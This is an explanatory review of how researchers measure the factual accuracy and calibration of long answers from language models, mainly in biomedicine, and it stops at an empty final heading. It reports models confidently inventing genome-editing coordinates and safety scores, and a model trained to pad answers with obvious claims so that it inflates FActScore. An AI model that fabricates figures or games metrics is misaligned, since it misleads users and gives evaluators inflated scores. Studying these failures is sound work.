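# Measuring the accuracy and calibration of long answers from language models in specialised fields

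## What makes a long answer accurate, and what makes it calibrated?

Many people now use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to answer questions in medicine, biology, law and other specialised fields. The models often reply with a long-form answer, which is a paragraph or more that makes several factual claims. Researchers test these answers for accuracy, which is how much of the answer is true, and calibration, which is how well the confidence the model expresses matches how often it is right. Much of this research uses biomedicine, because doctors and biologists have written and marked more test questions than specialists in other fields.

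### One question, eight claims

BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions from expert annotators, includes a question about which gene is most commonly mutated in Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited disorder that progressively destroys nerve cells. The reference answer, meaning the one approved by the makers of the question set, is HEXA. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) turned the question into a request for a paragraph and gave it to a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, that they had trained to give correct answers. The model's paragraph named HEXA and then explained the disease. It can reasonably be split into eight claims, meaning statements that a reader can check one at a time. All eight can be checked against *Therapeutic Strategies For Tay-Sachs Disease*, a review by Picache, Zheng and Chen (2022).

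| Claim in the paragraph | Verdict | What Picache and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| HEXA is the gene usually mutated in Tay-Sachs | True | Mutations in HEXA cause the disease |
| HEXA codes for the alpha subunit of the enzyme hexosaminidase A | True | The same |
| The enzyme breaks down hexosamine, a sugar in cell membranes | False | It cuts one sugar unit off GM2 ganglioside, a fatty molecule in the membranes of nerve cells |
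| A mutation stops production of the alpha subunit | Overstated | There are over 130 known mutations, and some leave a misfolded or weakened enzyme |
| Hexosamine builds up in the cells | False | GM2 ganglioside builds up |
| The disease damages the nervous system and can kill | True | Children with the commonest form die at around four |
| The disease is rare | True | About one in 100,000 births |
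| It mainly affects Ashkenazi Jews | Overstated | Incidence is higher in that population, and in some others |

The false claims are plausible because the enzyme is named after hexosamine and removes a sugar unit chemically related to it. A biochemist would question the third row, but most other readers would have no reason to, since the wrong sentences have the same tone and level of detail as the right ones.

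Some experimental evidence suggests that lay readers miss such errors. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* reports a study in which 300 participants rated medical answers. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform, and others from a language model, whose answers physicians had sorted into high and low accuracy. The participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors', and on average they rated the low-accuracy answers much like the doctors'. Because they judged whole answers, the result does not show how often readers would catch a particular false sentence, but it gives little reason to expect that they often would.

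Factual precision is the share of an answer's checkable claims that are true. For the Tay-Sachs paragraph, it is 50% (four of eight claims) if a marker rejects the overstated claims and 75% (six of eight) if the marker accepts them. The number of claims depends on the method used to split the answer. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) split 300 medical answers into claims and got 13.6 per answer with their own procedure and 28.6 with an older one designed for biographies.

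Factual recall is the share of the required facts that an answer includes. Suppose a geneticist requires five: the gene, the subunit, the build-up of GM2 ganglioside, the recessive inheritance (a patient needs a faulty copy from each parent) and the nerve damage. The paragraph includes three, so its recall is 60%. An answer of just "HEXA" would have perfect precision but only 20% recall. Recall depends on who lists the required facts, because specialists can disagree about which ones to include.

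### Where false claims come from

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of documents.

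During pretraining, a language model learns to continue documents. To get it to answer questions, developers train it further on instructions paired with good replies, which is called instruction tuning. They often follow this with training that rewards the replies human or automatic raters prefer.

Neither stage makes the model look anything up. With retrieval, a search program fetches relevant passages and places them in the model's input before it writes. Automatic checkers, the programs that judge whether a claim has support, often use retrieval too. In one set-up that Huang and colleagues tried, a program searches medical papers, clinical reference articles and textbooks for the five passages most relevant to each claim, and a second language model then labels the claim true or false.

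A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that the model states confidently. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to pretraining. A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model that has rarely or never seen a person's birthday can only produce a plausible date. In a simplified setting, they prove that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text, even if that text contains no errors. If a fifth of birthdays occur exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these occur many times in the training text.

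Many specialist facts are more like birthdays than capitals, so we would expect more hallucination in specialised fields. This is an extrapolation, because the theorem applies to models before instruction tuning, and later training removes many such errors.

*PEN-STACK* (2026), a study of language models in genome editing, asked three models to plan a correction of the HEXA gene for Tay-Sachs disease and to give six figures, including the target coordinate, a risk score and a safety verdict. No model declined to give any of the figures, and the researchers marked all of them as fabricated. One model put the target on chromosome 14, but HEXA is on chromosome 15. The models gave safety scores of 0.81, 0.68 and 7.

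### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that a claim or an answer is correct. A model can state its confidence in words or as a percentage. Researchers can also estimate it by asking the same question several times and counting how often the same answer comes back. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Comparing the replies showed that the model was guessing, which no single reply would have revealed.

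Band and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 2 to express its confidence, and asked it the same Tay-Sachs question. Its answer gave a 70% likelihood to HEXA and 30% to GAA, a gene associated with a different inherited disorder, Pompe disease. One answer cannot show whether 70% was the right number. Checking that requires collecting every claim to which the model gave 70% and counting how many are true. The model is calibrated at that level if about 70% of them are true, and overconfident if only 40% are. In the same way, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

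The count has to include the other claims in the paragraph. The same answer gave the wrong enzyme for GAA, and introduced it with a mild "I believe". A reader needs to know how often claims introduced that way are correct, just as they do for claims given 70% confidence.

Accuracy and calibration can come apart. Imagine two models that each make a hundred claims.

- Model A gets ninety right and presents all hundred as certain.
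- Model B gets only sixty right. It gives 90% confidence to forty of its claims, of which thirty-six are true, and 40% confidence to the other sixty, of which twenty-four are true.

Model A is far more accurate, but ten of the claims it states as certain are false, and the reader can't tell which ones. Model B is perfectly calibrated. A reader who keeps only the claims Model B states with 90% confidence has forty statements that are about as reliable as Model A's, and knows how far to trust them.

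Band and colleagues found something similar with real models in 2024. They had a simulated reader answer trivia questions using only the paragraphs that each model wrote. The reader was right 78% of the time with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and 65% of the time with the researchers' much smaller Llama 2 model. But the average gap between the reader's confidence and accuracy was 0.22 with GPT-4 and 0.11 with the Llama 2 model. Although both models are long out of date, they still show that more accurate answers can be worse calibrated.

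Good calibration alone does not make confidence useful. Band and colleagues point out that a model could give every claim the same confidence, equal to its own average accuracy. If Model B had put 60% on all hundred claims, it would still be perfectly calibrated, but its reader could no longer tell which claims were more likely to be true.

"Calibration" also has a second meaning in theoretical papers. Kalai and colleagues use it for the match between the probabilities a pretrained model gives to pieces of text and how often such text occurs. They argue that a well-behaved model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should avoid giving plausible guesses that its training text would make likely. Such a model could still be correct 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence.

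### Why a high exam score settles neither

The most familiar evidence of medical knowledge in language models is their very good scores on multiple-choice exams. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on four sets of medical questions. The best two scored 94.7% on questions from the United States licensing exam, where the expert baseline is 87% and the pass mark is 60%.

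A multiple-choice exam includes the right answer among the options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the options and asked for the answer in free text, mean accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model's accuracy fell, by between 24 and 40 percentage points, and the two models with specialised medical training fell the most. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with seven models and 1,035 diagnostic cases, where accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. On one set of dermatology cases, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 100% with options and 84.8% without.

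It is harder to say how much of the fall reflects missing knowledge. Blind guessing would account for only about six of the 31 points, since a model that could answer about 76% of the questions and picked at random among four options for the rest would score 82.3%. Ruling out implausible options probably explains more. Some exam questions also depend on their options ("which of the following...") and have no single right answer without them.

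Another language model usually marks free-text answers, which introduces error. An independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts that Nananukul and Kejriwal sampled from their automatic judge. But in Fang and colleagues' study, two resident physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches the judge had accepted, so the true free-text scores there may be even lower than reported.

Memorisation also contributes to the score. Exam questions circulate online and may appear in training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed the models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models succeeded about a quarter of the time, and models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. But every model correctly answered more than half of all the questions without being able to reconstruct them, so memorised questions cannot account for most of the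 score.

However, *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a test built on hospital discharge summaries, found a correlation of 0.948 between multiple-choice and free-text accuracy across 23 models. Multiple-choice scores can therefore be a good guide to which of two models is better, but they can't reliably show how good either model is, because a correlation that high is possible even if every model scores thirty points lower on free text.

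A more basic limitation remains even without answer options, because all of these tests mark only one item per question. The first Tay-Sachs paragraph would earn full marks for naming HEXA, and its account of the enzyme would not be marked. Huang and colleagues make this objection to multiple-choice tests in medicine, arguing that they can measure knowledge but that hallucinations arise in free responses.

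Exam scores don't measure confidence well either. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

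### What a test has to measure

A test of long answers in a specialised field has to measure whether the claims are true, how well the model's confidence matches their accuracy, and how harder subject matter affects the results. To measure truth, researchers need a trustworthy source to check each claim against and a list of the facts that a good answer should include. To measure calibration, they need a numerical confidence score for every claim and a large set of claims they already know to be true or false.

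Measuring the effect of subject matter requires testing the same model with the same scoring on both everyday and specialist questions. Domain shift occurs when the questions used to test a method differ in kind from those used to train or tune it. Band and colleagues trained their Llama 2 model on trivia and then tested it on BioASQ. A worse result on BioASQ could come from the unfamiliar subject, harder questions, or both.

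## Where do expert question sets come from, and how do they differ from trivia?

Band and colleagues took their trivia questions from TriviaQA, which quiz enthusiasts wrote. TriviaQA differs from BioASQ in subject, in how common its facts are, and in how correct answers with unexpected wording are marked. Each of these differences can change a model's score.

### How specialists build BioASQ

BioASQ is a competition, held yearly since 2012, for programs that process biomedical text. Its question-answering part is called Task B. According to *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023), 21 specialists from European universities, hospitals and research institutes had produced the Task B questions by then.

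A specialist starts with a question from their own work. They search PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical articles, and select enough articles to answer it. They then mark every passage, or snippet, that answers the question fully or partly. If the evidence is insufficient, they search again, and if it is still insufficient, they drop the question. Finally, they write a short "exact" answer and a one-paragraph "ideal" answer for other specialists in the field. Both answers must be based on the snippets, not on personal experience. Since 2016 the snippets have come only from abstracts.

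*Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports that the specialists added 280 questions in the fourteenth edition to the 5,729 from earlier years. The 6,009 questions fall into four types.

| Type | Example | Exact answer | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Do CpG islands colocalise with transcription start sites? | Yes or no | 1,606 |
| Factoid | Which virus is best known as the cause of infectious mononucleosis? | One name | 1,766 |
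| List | Which are the Raf kinase inhibitors? | Several names | 1,201 |
| Summary | How does dabigatran therapy affect aPTT in patients with atrial fibrillation? | None, only the paragraph | 1,436 |

The organisers tell the specialists to avoid controversial questions and questions without a clear answer in the literature. They also aim for questions on which a PubMed search returns between 10 and 60 articles. These criteria make marking easier but leave out much of what doctors want to know. In *Recent Advances in Automated Question Answering In Biomedical Domain*, Das Baksi (2021) cites an estimate that the literature can answer only about half of clinicians' questions. BioASQ therefore can't show how a model behaves when nobody knows the answer, which is when good calibration would be especially useful.

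A program marks the exact answers by comparing them with the reference. The specialist who wrote the question grades the paragraphs by hand, from 1 to 5, for recall, precision, repetition and readability. "Precision" here means that the paragraph contains only relevant information. There is no separate grade for factual accuracy, though a specialist would presumably mark down a false sentence.

### Two known faults in the references

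Genes, drugs and diseases often have several names. The specialists list the synonyms they can think of, and the scoring program rejects any other name, even a correct one. After each edition, the specialists read the competing systems' answers and add missing synonyms, so the first published scores are provisional. In the provisional 2026 results, the best systems got every yes/no question right when given the specialists' articles. On factoid questions, the best scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.59 across four batches, on a scale where 1 means that the right name always comes first. Naming a gene is harder than answering yes or no, but missing synonyms may explain part of the difference. Adding synonyms later only partly fixes the problem, because a newer model may use a correct name that no competitor submitted.

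The lists of supporting articles are also incomplete. The organisers first asked for every relevant article, found this unrealistic, and since 2016 have asked only for enough to answer the question with confidence. Krithara and colleagues report that when a second specialist independently answered some of the same questions, the two specialists' selections of articles and snippets overlapped by less than 50%, but their ideal answers agreed closely. The ideal answers are therefore more dependable than the article lists. An automatic checker that reads only the listed articles could mark a true claim in a long answer as unsupported because the evidence for it is in an article that nobody selected.

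BioASQ's difficulty also seems to depend on who writes the questions. In 2026, first-time specialist contributors wrote 64% of the new questions. The average top score for finding the right snippets fell from 0.244 in the provisional 2025 results to 0.095, and Nentidis and colleagues suggest that the new writers may be one reason.

### How TriviaQA differs

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* from 95,956 questions and answers on 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. The quiz writers were not writing for a computer test and supplied no evidence for their answers, so the researchers looked for documents afterwards. They entered each question, without its answer, into Bing, removed the trivia sites from the results, and downloaded the top ten remaining pages. They also collected Wikipedia articles on the people and things named in the question. They then kept the documents that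 contained the answer as a string of text.

A document can contain the answer to a question without supporting it. The answer to one question, about which 1961 film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, is *The Guns of Navarone*. A page about the film that never mentions the campaign contains the answer but does not support it. A person who read a sample of the documents could answer 79.7% of the questions from the Wikipedia articles and 75.4% from the web pages. This mismatch should be rarer in BioASQ, where the specialist reads the evidence before writing the answer.

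Facts in TriviaQA tend to appear on many websites, partly because quiz writers choose things that players have some chance of knowing. In a sample of 200 questions, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. The researchers strengthened this tendency by dropping about 13% of their original 110,495 questions because they had no document containing the answer. An ordinary search can therefore find the answer to nearly every remaining question, and there are about six documents per question.

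Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts implies that models should make fewer errors on such material. BioASQ's minimum of ten articles per topic excludes the most obscure topics, but those articles need not all state the fact in question. Specialist abstracts are also copied and retold online less often than the plot of a famous film, so the average BioASQ fact is probably rarer in training text. None of these papers counted how often the facts occur, so the size of the difference is unknown.

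TriviaQA also accepts more variant names, because most of its answers are Wikipedia titles and the marking program allows every alternative name that Wikipedia records. Even so, when Joshi and colleagues read 100 answers that the program had marked wrong, three were valid and another three had an incorrect reference answer. BioASQ accepts only the synonyms that a specialist remembered to list, so it probably rejects more correct answers. The marking could therefore explain some of the fall in a model's accuracy from trivia to biomedicine. To find out how much, researchers would need people to re-mark the rejected answers in both sets.

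### Questions from professionals, patients and research papers

Other research groups have built question sets for long answers. For ExpertQA, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 524 people in 32 fields, from law and medicine to music, through an online research platform. Each had formal education in their field and at least three years of work experience. They wrote 2,177 questions that had come up in their work or that they were curious about. The researchers asked for questions that no single web page would fully answer. Only 444 have a single unambiguous answer, while 853 describe a hypothetical situation and ask about it.

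Six systems answered the questions. Five were built on GPT-4, and the sixth was Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers split each answer into sentences, about six on average, and 484 of the experts rated the sentences in answers to their own questions on a five-point scale from definitely correct to definitely incorrect. The experts then edited the answers to remove errors. They rated just over half of the sentences definitely correct. With "probably correct" included, the share was above 85% in many fields, so the reported accuracy depends heavily on whether a researcher counts those sentences as correct. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that experts find it hard to be sure in a short time.

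ExpertQA has other limits. One sentence can contain several facts, and only one expert judged each sentence. The researchers re-checked a sample in medicine and engineering and, for most kinds of label, agreed with the expert more than 85% of the time. The edited answers are also less suited to measuring factual recall, because they began as a model's answer and may lack important facts that the model left out and the expert did not think to add.

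*K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,212 patient questions from real conversations on K Health, an online medical service. A program reduced the conversations to about 26,000 candidate questions, and medical professionals chose the ones that made sense without the patient's history. About two-thirds of the patients were between 26 and 45, so the set probably under-represents the illnesses of old age.

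Physicians answered only 201 of the questions. They could consult medical references but not language models, and another physician reviewed their work. Writing and reviewing the answers took about 400 hours and cost roughly $26,000, or about $130 per answer. GPT-4 then drafted a breakdown of the answers into separate statements, and six other doctors edited the draft, changing about 7% of it. They marked 892 of the resulting 1,589 statements as "must have" and the other 697 as "nice to have". For a question about high blood pressure in diabetic patients, one must-have statement is that treatment includes either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, but not both. The advice that patients can combine either one with certain other drugs is nice to have.

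A good answer to a K-QA question should contain every must-have statement and contradict no must-have or nice-to-have statement. This standard measures recall well, because doctors decided which facts matter. It measures truth less completely, because a false claim is missed unless one of the statements covers the same point. If the Tay-Sachs question had been in K-QA, the false account of the enzyme would have counted against the answer only if a doctor had written a statement about what the enzyme does.

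Physicians' time is the main obstacle to making such sets larger. MedLFQA, which Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *OLAPH*, combines K-QA with three older sets of health questions from the public, for a total of 4,948 questions. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for about four-fifths of them. To justify this, the researchers asked three medical experts to compare GPT-4's answers with the physicians' answers in K-QA. The experts judged that GPT-4 reasoned better and left out less of the important information. That is evidence of overall quality, but it does not show that every claim in the references is true. A model would lose marks for a correct claim that contradicts an error in a reference.

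GPT-4 also divided the answers into must-have and nice-to-have statements, and it seems to have labelled statements as must-have less readily than the physicians did. The physicians' K-QA answers average 4.4 must-have statements, while the answers GPT-4 wrote for the remaining K-QA questions are slightly longer but average only 2.4. Recall scores from the two sets are therefore not comparable.

For *DAHL*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) automated the process almost entirely. They gave GPT-4 the text of 2,519 biomedical papers and had it write possible exam questions. They then removed questions that make no sense without the paper, such as those mentioning "this study", which left 8,573 questions in 29 categories. One question is how often cystic lymphangioma, a rare malformation, occurs in live births. A language model with web search judges whether each claim in an answer is true, so the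 results depend on that model's accuracy. DAHL can measure factual precision but not recall, because it has no reference answers or lists of required facts.

| Set | Who wrote the questions | How many | What counts as correct | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ Task B | Biomedical specialists | 6,009 | A listed name or yes/no; for paragraphs, a high grade | A program; the question's writer for paragraphs |
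| TriviaQA | Quiz enthusiasts | 95,956 | The quiz answer or a Wikipedia alias | A program |
| ExpertQA | Professionals in 32 fields | 2,177 | A sentence rated definitely or probably correct | The question's writer |
| K-QA | Patients | 1,212 (201 with physicians' answers) | All must-have statements present, none contradicted | A language model |
| MedLFQA | Patients and the public | 4,948 | The same as K-QA | A language model |
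| DAHL | GPT-4, from research papers | 8,573 | A claim judged true | A language model with web search |

Newer sets put more of the effort into marking. In MedExpert, clinicians judge models' answers, and in HealthBench, physicians write marking criteria for each conversation. *ResearchQA* (2025) covers 75 academic fields, with questions and marking criteria drawn from survey articles, which summarise a field. Thirty-one annotators, nearly all doctoral students, assessed the quality of a sample. About half worked on natural language processing and only four in biomedicine, so most of the 75 fields had no specialist to check them.

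### Questions that a model has already seen

Contamination occurs when test questions and their answers are in a model's training data. TriviaQA's questions were on public websites before they became a test, and BioASQ's organisers publish each year's questions with their answers. A recent model's training data may well include both sets, and a model with web search may find them while answering.

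A question is contaminated if a model has memorised its answer and would fail on a similar question. Having read the abstract that supports the answer doesn't count as contamination, because that is how a model is supposed to learn the fact. In a long answer, contamination probably inflates the score for the main answer more than the factual precision of the whole paragraph. A model that remembers "HEXA" from BioASQ will name the right gene, but it still has to produce the rest of the paragraph, and no published exact answer covers those claims. Contamination could also make calibration look better than it is, because the model would be confident and right on the memorised questions.

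One defence is to use only questions written after a model's training ended. BioASQ provides a small number of these every year. With 280 questions, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The 2026 edition has only 71 new factoid questions, for which the margin is about twelve points. Some new questions may also repeat earlier ones, since BioASQ's release notes record that the organisers merged identically worded questions several times.

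### Answers that go out of date

Medical knowledge also changes after a specialist writes the reference. A list of Raf kinase inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs, leaves out any developed later. A model that names a newer one would be correct, but the program would mark it wrong, and if the model was confident, it would look overconfident. Krithara and colleagues acknowledge that the references use only articles available in the year of writing. The oldest questions in BioASQ are now 13 years old.

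BioASQ's organisers address this in a separate task called Synergy, in which specialists ask about developing topics without knowing whether an answer exists yet. Over four rounds, systems submit new articles and the specialists decide when there is enough evidence for an answer. In 2026 they judged the evidence sufficient for 61 of 63 new questions. They can also keep a question open into later years and revise its answer. The method suits changing knowledge well, but it takes a lot of specialists' time for few questions. DAHL's use of web search takes much less work and also keeps up with new findings, but the standard changes as the web changes, so scores from different years are not strictly comparable.

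Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues (2026), in *BioPulse-QA*, tried to address both problems by using new documents: 58 drug labels, 50 clinical trial records and 54 clinical guidelines. All were published between January 2024 and February 2025, after the stated training cutoff of the four models they tested. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers, and clinical experts reviewed them. Of the 2,280 question-answer pairs, only 922 are original. The rest are variants with different wording, added typing errors or a patient of a different age or sex.

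A new document can repeat old knowledge. One published example comes from the label of Iclusig, a leukaemia drug that US regulators first approved in 2012. Bhattarai and colleagues accept that related facts and phrasing may have been in the models' training data.

More importantly for long answers, BioPulse-QA gives the model the source text along with the question, and most answers are only a few words, such as a dose or "yes". This tests whether a model can find information in a document rather than recall it. On the clinical trial records, 83 of the 91 wrong answers were "Not available", in some cases when the text contained the answer. The scoring counts the words an answer shares with the reference, so it penalises synonyms much as BioASQ's scoring does.

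The set was also designed to be updated, using a largely automatic process that writes new questions as new documents appear. It needs an update now because its newest documents came out nearly two years ago, and current models may have trained on them.

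## How is a long answer turned into an accuracy score?

Researchers traditionally scored a paragraph by comparing its words with those of a reference answer. The best-known measure of this kind is ROUGE, which comes from research on summaries. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the words that appear in both texts. It then combines the fraction of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the answer to give a single score, which is 1 when the texts are identical.

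### Why shared words are a poor guide to truth

Suppose the reference answer is "Patients should not take more than 50 mg of the drug in a day."

| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients should not take more than 500 mg of the drug in a day | No, the dose is ten times too high | 0.93 |
| Patients should take more than 50 mg of the drug in a day | No, the "not" is missing | 0.96 |
| The maximum daily dose is 50 mg | Yes | 0.29 |

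The two dangerous answers score far higher than the correct one. ROUGE-1 gives every word the same weight, so a wrong number lowers the score very little, and even less in a longer text. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) describes the same weakness in measures for summaries.

In tests on medical text, too, factual errors lowered scores less than other changes did. Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, planted errors in a public set of 40 notes from doctors' appointments. Swapping the patient's sex lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.004 and inventing a normal examination finding lowered it by 0.016, while deleting 15% of the words at random lowered it by 0.081. Gupta and colleagues did not change doses or negations, but *Beyond Fluency* (2026) reports a test of negations in reports on spine scans. Reversing them lowered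 the scores by 6.6%, while superficial changes to a report's structure lowered BERTScore by 11.5% and another measure by 12.6%. BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by meaning, so the problem is not limited to exact matching.

The words an answer shares with a reference give some idea of how much of the reference it covers. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (2023) found that one version of ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score, correlated fairly well with factual recall, or how much of the reference a note included (0.64), but only weakly with hallucination, or false statements in the note (−0.20).

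### Splitting an answer and checking each claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the procedure that most later methods follow:

1. **Split.** A language model breaks the answer into claims, each with one piece of information.
2. **Retrieve.** A search program finds passages relevant to each claim in a chosen source, which was originally Wikipedia.
3. **Judge.** A language model reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim.
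4. **Average.** The answer's score is the share of its claims that have support, and the model's score is the mean over all its answers.

The check of the Tay-Sachs paragraph in the first section followed much the same steps by hand. Splitting the answer into claims matters because a sentence is too large a unit to grade. In the biographies that ChatGPT wrote for the study, the average sentence contained 4.4 claims, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

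Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. They first had human annotators do the splitting and judging, which cost about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These systems are long out of date, but two patterns are relevant to specialist answers. Precision fell sharply for people who are rarely mentioned in training text, from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts. It also fell towards the end of each biography, so a test that marks only the main answer could overstate the accuracy of the rest.

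Choices about how to average the answers can change the score considerably. Every answer has equal weight, whatever its length. If a model gives one answer with two claims, both supported, and another with forty claims, ten of them supported, it scores 62.5%, although only 29% of its claims are supported. Refusals are left out of the average, so a model can raise its score by declining the harder questions.

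The published figures imply that FActScore also counts claims irrelevant to the question as failures. These made up about 16% of PerplexityAI's claims, often because the system had copied irrelevant search results. Without them, its score would have been about 85%.

FActScore also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong dose lowers the score no more than a wrong date. It relies on the assumptions that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim and that the source does not contradict itself. Wikipedia biographies come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but medical research often does not, because studies of the same treatment can have conflicting results.

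### Adding recall

FActScore does not measure recall, so it misses omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the line of succession but never explains how she got back into it and became queen.

To score long answers for accuracy, Wei and colleagues (2024) created LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics, and SAFE, a program that checks claims with Google Search. SAFE also rewrites vague claims so they make sense by themselves and drops any that seem irrelevant (Song, Kim and Iyyer, *VERISCORE*, 2024). The scoring formula uses three numbers: S, the number of supported claims; N, the number of unsupported claims; and K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall.

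- Precision = S / (S + N)
- Recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If no claims are supported, F1 is 0. An answer with 18 supported and 6 unsupported claims, scored against a target of 32, has a precision of 18/24 (0.75), a recall of 18/32 (0.56) and an F1 of 0.64. The table compares this answer with three variations.

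| Answer | S | N | K | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original answer | 18 | 6 | 32 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| A single supported claim | 1 | 0 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| The original plus 14 supported and 14 unsupported claims | 32 | 20 | 32 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| The original with a lower target | 18 | 6 | 11 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

As the second row shows, the formula stops a model from getting a high score by making one safe claim. But in the third row, adding text that is only half supported raises the score from 0.64 to 0.76. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1 favours longer answers. That could be a serious fault in medicine, where a patient may be better off with the shorter answer than with one that adds fourteen true statements and fourteen doubtful ones.

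The last row shows how much the score depends on K. Both targets come from Song and colleagues, who used 32 for LongFact and 11 for everyday conversations with chatbots. They set K to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers to each kind of question, so adding models that write longer answers could raise K and lower every other model's score. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question and cannot be worked out from what models write. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports the number of supported claims instead of using K. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses the formula, with GPT-5 as the underlying model and the median number of supported claims as K.

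A deeper problem is that any K supported claims earn full recall. A reply to the Tay-Sachs question could make 32 true claims about the history of the disease and get a recall of 1 without naming HEXA. Recall defined this way is closer to a length target than to a measure of factual recall.

Jafari and colleagues try to measure factual recall itself. Their program retrieves documents about the question and extracts facts from them. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and importance to the topic, then checks whether the answer covers it. When all facts had equal weight, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, covered 42.6% of the facts on LongFact and 9.1% on biographies.

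The newer model's precision on the biographies was only 13.3%, whereas the older ChatGPT had scored 58.3% on biographies of the same 183 people. The newer model is unlikely to have been so much worse. Min and colleagues' annotators could consult all of English Wikipedia, but Jafari and colleagues' judge had only the retrieved passages, and most of the claims it rejected were missing from those passages rather than contradicted by them. Scores from different checking procedures are therefore not comparable, even when the questions are the same.

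### Deciding which claims count

FActScore and SAFE try to check nearly everything in an answer, including statements that need no checking. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" as a claim. It also extracted four overlapping claims from one description of a museum on Saint Helena, the first being "Longwood House is a place."

VeriScore extracts only checkable claims, which it defines as claims that describe one event or state with enough detail to identify the people and things involved. It ignores advice, opinions and fiction. It also reads the neighbouring sentences so that it can replace "he" or "it" with a name. When three people compared lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

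A checkable claim may still be hard to check. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google's search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. VeriScore counts both inconclusive and contradicted claims as unsupported. If the search results were reliable, the share of true claims could have been between 55% and 97%. Low precision may therefore mean that an answer's claims are false, or only that they are hard to find online, which is more likely with specialist facts.

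Models can also raise their precision with obviously true statements. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. They trained a small open model, Mistral, to write biographies full of vague and obvious statements, and its FActScore rose from 54% to 83%. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82% after the same training.

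Their remedy is a filter, called Core, between splitting and checking. It never keeps two claims if one follows from the other, and it favours claims that are hard to guess from generalities such as "this person is famous". With the filter, the score of the obvious biographies fell from 83% to 36%, while that of Mistral's normal biographies fell only from 54% to 50%.

The trick worked less well on medical questions, which Jiang and colleagues took from ExpertQA and scored with SAFE. Mistral's normal answers already had a precision of 83%. Obvious answers scored about the same, and repetitive ones scored 87%. The filter lowered the normal answers to 71%, a larger drop than for biographies, which suggests that more of the supported claims in the medical answers were obvious or overlapping. Repetition alone seems to have little effect on the scores of ordinary answers, since *DnDScore* (2024)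 reports that removing duplicate claims changed FActScore by no more than 2% in most setups. Padding is probably a greater danger when developers train a model to get a high score.

### Why medical advice is hard to split

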